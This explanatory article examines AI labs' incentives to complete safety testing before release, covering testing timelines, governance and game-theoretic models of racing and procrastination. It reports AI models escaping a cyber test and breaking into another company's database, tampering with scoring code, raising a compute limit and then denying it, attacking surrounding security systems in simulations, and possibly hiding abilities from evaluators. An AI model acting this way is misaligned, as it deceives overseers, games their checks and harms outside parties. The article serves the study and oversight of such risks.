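# Incentives that lead AI labs to complete safety work before releasing models

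## Safety work before a model release and who decides when it is finished

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the large AI models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and each releases a new model every few months. Safety work means the evaluations for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse and reports of findings that a company completes, or has promised to complete, before it releases a model. The work takes staff time and a good deal of computing power, and rivals may release their own models in the meantime. The company delayed by the work also decides, for the most part, when the work is finished, which is why its incentives matter.

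An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which a company runs to inform decisions such as whether to release it. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk of a released model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering out misuse, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Each large developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of ability requires. A threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

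### From training to release

OpenAI slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra because of test results, then released it on 3 September 2026. The launch is an example of most of the steps in safety work before a release.

Testing starts before training ends. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and testers may examine a different checkpoint from the one customers get. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Developers also test versions without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI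 still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out.

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI runs automated tests first and decides in advance which scores count as a warning. When it needs more evidence, it adds slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

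The slower work mattered for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did well on that set too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In later tests run by experts, it broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

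OpenAI compared these results with its thresholds. A model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. By 1 September, the company had concluded that it had. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

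The safeguards had to cover people who misuse the model and also a model that acts without authorisation, which had already happened at OpenAI in July. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, published in Transformer, describes how the company's own models escaped from a cyber test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added monitoring that can halt suspicious activity, and limited advanced cyber use to a small group of testers at first. It then tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation where the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in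 none.

AI labs have outside organisations do some of their testing. Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested whether hidden instructions in outside content could hijack Astra, and Forkast lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research among the other outside testers. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic. But outside tests rarely replace a lab's own. Anthropic ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations itself, and OpenAI promises outside evaluation only when it judges that a release warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible".

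The last document is the system card (some companies call it a model card), in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI published Astra's on the day of release and kept revising it. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a statement six days after release that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. That caveat applies to the zero in the simulation. On 22 September OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had misconfigured.

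### Who can stop a release

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI compiles the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. It sends both to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

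OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership. OpenAI set it up as an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The board may reverse leadership's decisions, so either the board or the chief executive can stop a release, but only the chief executive has to approve it.

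OpenAI has since added steps. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before public release. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. It also writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, wording that does not require such a review.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the company's shareholders. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers do not include a veto over releases.

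Governments have limited say over when this work is finished. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety practices of the largest developers, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told Transformer that the laws don't require those practices to meet a minimum standard of quality.

### Four ways in which the work falls short

A shortfall is a gap between the safety work a company planned or promised and what it had done by release. Without a plan or promise to compare against, outsiders can say only that the company did little.

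A company skips safety work when it fails to run a test or publish a report, unless its rules allow the omission. For example, Anthropic may leave out its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, when the new model is no more capable than earlier ones and the result would be unlikely to change the assessment.

Work is shortened when a lab runs a test with less time, fewer testers or less effort than planned. Outsiders can't easily see this because the system card still reports a result. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving out these techniques can make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic judged the risk of greatly underestimating the model's abilities to be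 low.

Safety work is postponed when a company finishes it after release, so that the public uses the model before anyone knows the result. The corrections to Astra's system card were not postponed work, because OpenAI had published the card on time and was fixing it. A company can postpone safeguards as well as tests. A 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to reducing risk to "acceptable levels" in the interim if it could not put required safeguards in place immediately.

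A company can also complete every test but lower the standard, so that a model that would have failed now passes. It can do this by raising the threshold for concern, switching to an easier test or requiring weaker safeguards. This is the most open to dispute of the four, because frameworks also change for good reasons. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The longer interval may well be the better rule, but a company that only wanted more time could have made the same change and given the same reason.

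OpenAI rewrote its framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. In the same version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A rewrite was therefore due, and its timing alone does not show that OpenAI loosened the framework.

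### What a delay costs, and who pays

A company can estimate the cost of a week's delay. It loses sales and perhaps customers to a rival, and the tests occupy its staff and computers. The safeguards also cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The benefit of a check is much harder to see. Most checks find nothing that would have caused a disaster, and when one does, nobody can measure the disaster it prevented. The benefit also comes later than the downsides, and people tend to give extra weight to immediate downsides (present bias). Much of the benefit goes to people outside the lab. For example, when OpenAI's models escaped, they broke into another company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the episode to an aircraft crashing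 during a test flight onto people who were never passengers.

Some invented numbers make the gap plain. Suppose that a week's delay costs a company $20 million, and that a check has a 1 in 200 chance of catching a fault that would otherwise do $10 billion of damage. On average the check saves $50 million, so for society as a whole it is worth the wait. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, though, its own average saving is $5 million, and the delay leaves it $15 million worse off. More generally, waiting pays for the company only if

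*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the check prevents the harm, *H* the size of the harm, *s* the share that falls on the company and *C* the cost of the delay. For society the condition is the same without *s*.

Competition with a rival strengthens a company's incentive to cut safety evaluations short. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both finish their evaluations and 2 if both cut them short, while a company that cuts them short alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each company then earns more by cutting its evaluations short, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). The Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, is therefore for both to cut them short, although both would earn more if both finished.

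The outcome depends on the payoffs. If the only company to cut its tests short earned 2.5 instead of 4, because customers left or an accident set it back, then both companies finishing their tests would also be an equilibrium. Several forces lower the payoff for cutting tests short alone.

If a company skips a promised test and its model then does harm the test would have caught, the company's reputation suffers and an injured party can cite the broken promise in court. OpenAI and Anthropic both have channels for staff to report breaches of the company's safety framework, and a researcher who gets no answer can resign and say why. Regulators can turn a promise into a legal duty, though so far they mostly require companies to describe what they do.

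Customers give labs reasons both to add safety checks and to limit them. A bank will want a model that does not leak its data. But OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and a customer whose task stops halfway may prefer a rival with fewer checks.

The company's own exposure to an accident may be the most immediate of these incentives. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure as a possible target of a model with Critical cyber ability. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. An accident can therefore use up the weeks a developer might have hoped to save on testing.

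### Evidence that competition was the cause

People often say that competition makes AI companies careless, and the argument above gives a reason to expect it. Showing that it happened in a particular case requires four things: a check the company had planned, with a date or length; a rival's release, or signs that the company expected one; a later change to the schedule; and a record linking that change to the rival's actual or expected release, such as a message, meeting minutes or testimony from someone who took part in the decision.

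The link between pressure to release and weaker testing is easy to assume but hard to establish, because testing time can also shrink for harmless reasons. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed automated evaluations that could keep up. An automated test that runs overnight may replace one that took experts a month without any loss, or it may be a worse test. Testing time falls in either case, so a shorter schedule alone doesn't show that testing got worse. General reports of pressure are also weak evidence, since a company can be under pressure and still run every test on its list.

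In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, David Janků writes that Uber's engineers disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car before a fatal crash in 2018 because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside competitors' vehicles. An investigator can establish the disabled brake and the death from the car, but would need the engineers' own words or documents to establish their motive. Similarly, press reports that OpenAI gave testers less time with its o3 model than with GPT-4 don't by themselves show that competition was the reason.

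## OpenAI's testing time from GPT-4 to o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff and outside testers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the newspaper's report that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and days with o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. OpenAI released o3 five days after the article appeared.

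The newspaper's sources also said the tests had become less thorough and that testers lacked resources. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be becoming more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that, according to a person who knew about GPT-4's testing, testers discovered some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months in. A test lasting a few days would have ended long before then. But testers may have spent part of those two months working out what to test, and they can repeat in a day a test that took weeks to invent. The GPT-4 example therefore supports long tests for new kinds of danger more than for familiar ones.

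The comparison between six months and a few days is also inexact. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects public statements about how long outside testers had each model. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not state how long each expert had access. For o3, OpenAI reported in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* that METR's work on earlier checkpoints of the two models spanned 15 days. Both accounts of o3 can be true, since some testers may have had days while METR had two weeks. But the six months probably refer to GPT-4's whole testing period, while the days refer to individual testers' access. Outside testing probably did become much shorter, but these figures are not enough to calculate by how much.

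The reports are weaker evidence about why testing time fell. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, but they were anonymous, and it is unclear whether any of them helped set the schedule. There is also no published plan for how long o3's tests should have taken, so outsiders can compare them only with GPT-4's. One person involved in testing o3 gave a different reason, saying that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Customer demand could rush a company just as much even if it had no rivals.

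A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that information about safety procedures was so divided up inside the company that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept the promise.

### One week for GPT-4o

The shortening of tests is better documented for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post described it that July in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun. Testers then completed the framework's evaluations in a single week, although some employees complained.

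A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the tests took a week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do it. Critics also say the tests took a week, but they dispute that this was enough.

OpenAI had a substantial defence. The team had started dry runs a few weeks before the launch so it could start testing as soon as the model was ready. It had also booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the representative had raised the tight timing with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company hadn't cut corners, had held back some multimedia features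 for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan changed OpenAI's incentives. Without it, a bad result in the final week would have forced the company to cancel a public launch, so everyone involved would have had reason to explain the result away. With an older version ready, OpenAI could keep its launch date and still act on a bad result, which lowers the cost of delay in the inequality given earlier. But the plan worked only if a week of testing was long enough to reveal a danger and someone then had time to interpret the results. The preparedness team had already warned the Safety Advisory Group that its time for analysis would be limited.

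The week also covered only the framework's evaluations. According to miclchen, OpenAI gave red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) access to versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June. Their access began about ten weeks before the launch and continued after it, perhaps because OpenAI was still testing the features it had held back.

OpenAI may have finished the most important tests of GPT-4o on time, but customers used the model for 12 weeks before they could read a full account of them. OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August. METR's report on the model came out a day earlier, according to the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

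The Post's sources blamed the hurry on a launch date, which a company can set for many reasons, so none of this establishes that a rival caused it. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. In their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May because he had learned that Google would present new Gemini models the next day. They also allege that this compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

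The GPT-4o case would meet the full standard of evidence set out earlier if internal messages or sworn testimony confirmed the Raines' claims. That standard requires a planned length of testing, a rival's event, a changed date and a record connecting them. The complaint alone isn't enough, because its claims are the plaintiffs' allegations. The public dates fit their account, but two companies that tend to launch products in spring could also have picked neighbouring days by chance.

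### A study of four companies

Evidence from several companies could show whether OpenAI's experience is part of a wider pattern. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps formal ethical oversight that has little effect on its decisions. This differs from ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly to improve its image. Ethics suppression can occur even when everyone on the review committee is sincere.

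Frimpong describes several ways this can happen. Reviewers may be able to advise but not to challenge a decision, or leaders may rank speed above the reviewers' concerns. Responsibility may be split among legal, security, policy and product teams so that nobody is accountable for a problem. Faster development can also leave reviewers too little time, which he calls "temporal compression". The GPT-4o episode fits this last description well because OpenAI had an advisory group and a written framework but gave the group little time with the results.

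Frimpong concludes that stronger competition can weaken oversight even where a company has established responsible-AI practices. His method can illustrate that claim but can't establish it, because the companies he chose all promote responsible AI and all face intense competition, with none facing little competition for comparison. A researcher would need such a company, or records from the same company before and after a rival's launch, to separate the effect of competition from that of rapid growth or weak management. Frimpong presents the design as a way to explore how organisations work, not to isolate causes. He also allows that some companies keep strong oversight under pressure.

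The study is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should ask for. An investigator can learn little about a safety committee's influence from the document that established it. They would learn more from finding out when the committee received the results, how long it had to read them and whether it had ever changed a release.

### What automation can replace

OpenAI's main reply to the Financial Times was that automating many tests let it do more in less time. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, which also covers how the company may respond to rivals' releases.

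The reply is strong. In one o3 test, OpenAI had the model attempt more than 100 hacking challenges 16 times each. Software can run these attempts side by side and repeat them on the next checkpoint. OpenAI could also run such tests throughout o3's training, so the days just before release were only the last part of the testing.

Large numbers of attempts matter most for rare behaviour. METR found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that scored it. If a model misbehaves with probability *r* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

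1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If a model shows a behaviour in 1% of attempts, 20 attempts would reveal it about 18% of the time and 300 attempts about 95% of the time. More computing power can therefore make up for fewer days of testing, if the testers know what to look for.

METR's findings also show why the choice of tests matters as much as the number of runs. In one task, where o3 had to speed up a computation, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, or about 21%. Without that task, testers would have judged the model more favorably, and running the other tasks a thousand more times might not have corrected that judgment.

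People still have to design such tests and decide what a score means. For the biology tests, OpenAI wrote questions and detailed marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens, and had a biosecurity expert check the automatic marking. It also recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set a human baseline for a test on faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI can reuse this work on later models, which supports its argument that testing has become faster. But people have to write a harder test once models do so well that the old one no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI noted that one of its main biology tests was already approaching that point with o3.

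METR's (2026) test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the limits of automation more clearly. METR ran its standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left out the affected attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement and relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI abilities. Running the tasks took little human effort, but METR's staff still had to judge what the results meant.

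The newspaper's sources also raised a complaint that automation doesn't address. OpenAI had said it would fine-tune its models, or train them further on specialised data, to see how dangerous they could become if misused, for example to make biological weapons. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods.

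The o3 system card, published after the article, addresses part of the criticism. OpenAI reported that it had tested a version of o3 trained not to refuse, but removing refusals may not add knowledge the way training on specialised biological data might. An attacker with such data could perhaps get more out of a model than OpenAI's testers did. OpenAI judged that o3 had not reached its "High" threshold in biology, but wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. If the tests underestimated o3's capabilities even modestly, the model could therefore have been above the threshold.

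### Testing an earlier checkpoint

A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that the company's testing of checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

For o3, OpenAI tested several checkpoints and then reran its automated tests on the release candidates. It gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and release candidates, although it described METR's 15 days of work as covering the earlier ones. METR still found the cheating. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave o3 or the smaller o4-mini a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and then denied doing so. Short tests on unfinished models can evidently reveal important behaviour.

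Tests on an earlier checkpoint leave doubt about what the testers failed to find. Training after the checkpoint may add abilities, or it may add refusals that make the released model safer. Final automated tests can detect either change if it affects what they measure. Suppose experts spend two weeks trying and failing to get dangerous biology advice from a checkpoint, and the release candidate later gets the same scores as the checkpoint on multiple-choice biology questions. The matching scores give some reason to think the experts would fail again, but could miss changes such as the newer model becoming better at guiding someone through a long experiment. The experts would have to repeat at least some of their work on the release candidate to check for such changes.

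According to OpenAI's summary of METR's o3 evaluation, METR concluded that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model. The model might conceal its full abilities, for instance. This problem would remain even if testers always got the final model, and METR recommended testing during development as well.

METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's raw reasoning, but it could not rule out that training would teach later models to hide misbehaviour better. Checking that would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which a pre-release test does not provide.

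### How evaluations fall behind

Evaluators can also fall behind even when no company cuts testing short. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models how long AI systems can have an ability before evaluators detect it, using METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete as an illustration. In the simulations, evaluators who carried on as usual with a limited budget were vulnerable to substantial delays in detection.

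A simple calculation, separate from Bova's model, shows why a delay matters when abilities grow quickly. If the length of task AI systems can handle doubles every *D* months, and the evaluators' latest sound measurement is *L* months old, the best systems can handle tasks about 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the evaluators believe. With a doubling time of four months, the true length would be about 1.4 times the measured one after a two-month delay, and four times after an eight-month delay.

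Bova found that METR's logistic method reduced the delays and recommends that evaluators use it more where it suits the risk. METR gives a system tasks of many lengths, fits an S-shaped curve to its chance of success, and finds the task length at which that chance is one half. The method probably helps because evaluators learn something from every task, including the easy ones, rather than having to wait for a system to pass one especially hard test.

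His results make it harder to attribute delays to rivalry alone. If budgets alone can cause long delays, a late discovery doesn't prove that a company rushed, and spending more on evaluation might help even if competition didn't ease. But the simulations use data on one kind of ability, measured by task length, which is unusually easy to put on a single scale. Evaluators have no equally simple measure of a model's willingness to deceive or its usefulness to someone making a weapon.

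### Testing times after o3

Outside testers' time with OpenAI's models did not shrink steadily. The table lists testing periods that companies or testers have made public, mostly collected by miclchen. It omits many tests whose length nobody disclosed.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
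| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had more than twice as long with o3 as with either of the two earlier models in the table. It reported at the time that it could not put a confident upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. With GPT-5, it got more time and more information. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading, and the answers increased the testers' confidence, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming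 on purpose. A longer test without OpenAI's answers and access to the model's reasoning might have been less useful.

Even so, all of these periods are shorter than the European Union's benchmark. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 come closest, at about 15 business days.

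The figures for 2026 are too few to show a trend, and they come from different organisations doing different work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. METR did not state how long it spent on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR said this review hadn't altered its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on confidential information.

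The clearest case in 2026 of an evaluator running out of time to test a model involves Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. This explanation links a missing result to the time a proper test would have needed, and the press reports about o3 do not establish such a link. However, it is not evidence that competition with a rival influenced Anthropic's release date.

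## A model of delay: present bias and the prize for finishing first

A company can leave safety work too late even without pressure from a rival, for the same reason that people put off chores. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this kind of delay, and one model adds a race for a prize between two parties who both tend to procrastinate. In that model, competition can make both finish sooner, the opposite of what critics of AI companies usually expect. Whether the result applies to AI labs depends on what a party has to finish to win the prize.

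### How small delays add up

The economist George Akerlof (1991), in *Procrastination and Obedience*, argued that people can lose a great deal through a series of small errors. His best-known example was a package that he kept meaning to send. The computer scientists Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, retell the story with simple algebra. Each day of delay means a loss of *x*, because nobody can use what is in the package. Sending it takes effort *k*, whichever day Akerlof does it, so he should send it at once.

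Suppose, though, that he multiplies any cost that falls today by a factor *b*, which is greater than 1, and counts later costs at their true value. The factor *b* measures his present bias. Sending the package today feels like *b* × *k*, and sending it tomorrow feels like *k* + *x*. He therefore waits whenever

(*b* − 1) × *k* > *x*.

If sending the package takes effort worth 10, each day's delay loses him 2, and *b* is 1.5, then sending it today feels like losing 15 and sending it tomorrow feels like losing 12. He faces the same comparison the next morning and waits again. After 30 days he has lost 60 by putting off a task that takes effort worth 10. Akerlof sent the package only because a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

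The model assumes that the person is naive, which means that he expects to behave sensibly tomorrow and never learns that he won't.

Kleinberg and Oren extended this idea to tasks with several steps. They draw a task as a graph whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps, each requiring some effort. At every point the agent picks the route that feels easiest, takes one step and then reconsiders. In one of their examples, three routes have steps requiring 16, 2 and 2 units of effort (20 in total), 8, 8 and 8 (24), and 8, 2 and 16 (26). The last two routes share their first step. To an agent with a bias of 2, the routes feel like 36, 32 and 34, so it starts on the second. After the first step, the rest of the second route feels like 24 and the rest of the third like 20, so the agent switches. Its total effort is 26, the highest of the three.

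An agent can also abandon a task halfway. Suppose the first step takes 1 unit of effort, the second takes 4, and finishing brings a reward worth 7. A bias of 2 doubles the weight of the immediate step, so the whole task feels like 6 at the start and the agent begins. The second step then feels like 8, so the agent gives up, having spent 1 unit of effort without getting the reward.

The most damaging kind of graph is called a fan. At each point the agent can finish the task or wait for free, but each wait multiplies the cost of finishing by a factor *c*. The table shows a fan with a bias of 2, *c* = 1.5 and six possible delays.

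| Delays so far | True cost of acting now | Acting now feels like | Acting one step later feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 6.75 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 10.13 | 7.59 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 15.19 | 11.39 |
| 6 | 11.39 | 22.78 | no delays left |

Waiting feels better to the agent in every row but the last, so it incurs a cost of 11.4 for a task that would have cost 1. Any agent whose bias is greater than *c* does the same. Kleinberg and Oren proved that whenever a biased agent's cost relative to the lowest-cost route grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph contains a large fan.

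### Adding a rival

Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern (2020), in *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion*, put two agents with the same bias on the same graph. The first to finish wins a prize *R*, and they share it equally if they tie. Each agent judges its next step by

perceived cost = *b* × (cost of the next step) + (cost of the cheapest remaining path) − (expected prize).

The expected prize depends on the rival's route, so the agent weighs it when choosing the remaining path.

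In the fan in the table, if the rival acts at once, an agent who also acts now earns half the prize *R*, and acting feels like 2 − *R*/2. Waiting means losing the race and feels like 1.5. The two feel equal when the prize is 1, and the agent prefers to act when it is larger. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both agents to act at once. In general, the prize has to be at least 2(*b* − *c*), which is small compared with the 11.4 that each agent would otherwise spend.

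If the rival will wait until the last moment, the agent would win the whole prize by acting either today or tomorrow. The prize therefore makes no difference to the comparison, and the agent keeps waiting until only one delay is left. Acting then feels like a cost of 15.19 − *R*, while waiting and tying feels like a cost of 11.39 − *R*/2, so the agent prefers to act only if the prize is more than about 7.6.

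For prizes between 1 and 7.6, therefore, the fan has two equilibria, one in which both agents work promptly and one in which both delay as long as possible. Competition can stop procrastination in this model, but both agents may keep delaying if each expects the other to delay.

A direct payment would be safer in this fan. Paying each agent 0.5 for acting at once costs as much in total as a prize of 1. If paid slightly more than 0.5, each agent would act at once whatever it expected its rival to do, so delay would no longer be an equilibrium. In other graphs, Saraf and colleagues point out, a prize can be much cheaper. A designer who pays directly has to pay at every step where the agent might stray, but a single prize stays at stake until the end.

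Their second theorem covers any task with a dominant path, which has the lowest total cost and is quicker than every other path. A prize of at least 2*b* times the highest cost of any step on that path guarantees an equilibrium in which both agents take it. For the fan in the table, the bound is 4, although a prize of 1 is enough. The bound rises in proportion to the number of competitors, because a tie splits the prize among more of them.

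Under the theorem's bound, splitting work into steps also reduces the prize needed. With a bias of 2, a task that takes 4 units of effort needs a prize of 16 if done in one step, but a prize of 4 if done in four equal steps.

### Larger prizes and unknown rivals

A larger prize does not always make the agents faster. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a bias of 10 can either choose a steady route of three steps or start with an effortless step. The effortless step leads to either a shortcut that takes a lot of effort or a slow route of four steps. The rival takes the steady route, and with a prize of 1, the agent does too.

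With a prize of 300, the agent plans to take the shortcut and win. The shortcut's final step costs 100, which seems worthwhile while it is still in the future. Once that step is next, its cost feels like 1,000, so the agent switches to the slow route and finishes after its rival. The larger prize makes the agent finish later because it leads the agent to start a plan that its present bias keeps it from completing.

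Saraf and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each agent knows its rival's bias. The agents then know only how biases are distributed, and on the fan each acts promptly if its own bias is below a certain level. For one distribution with many extreme values, the chance that an agent acts promptly is 1 − 2/*R*, or 80% with a prize of 10. But the other 20% wait until the end, and with the costs in the table the average cost is still about 3.1, three times the minimum. A prize can therefore make most agents act promptly and still leave much of the waste. Adding competitors helped little for this distribution when the prize grew in proportion to their number.

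### When the prize goes to the first release

Saraf and colleagues suggest that their model could describe two companies racing into a new market, where the first to launch gains a decisive advantage. In their example the task is entering the market, so the company that wins the prize has done the task. But an AI lab can often release a model without finishing the safety work, so the prize for releasing first may go to a lab that skipped that work.

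The following example applies the model to AI labs, using invented numbers. Two labs each choose whether to check their model before release or skip the check and release sooner. Skipping has downsides for the lab, including the losses it expects to bear from an accident. The first lab to release wins the prize, and if both release at the same time, they share it. The example leaves out present bias at first.

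If both labs check, each gets half the prize. A lab that skips while its rival checks gets the whole prize. Checking is therefore stable only if

(cost of skipping) − (cost of checking) ≥ *R*/2.

If skipping the safety check costs a lab more than doing it, but by less than half the prize for finishing first, the only equilibrium is for both labs to skip. This is the two-path case of a condition that Saraf and colleagues proved for agents without present bias.

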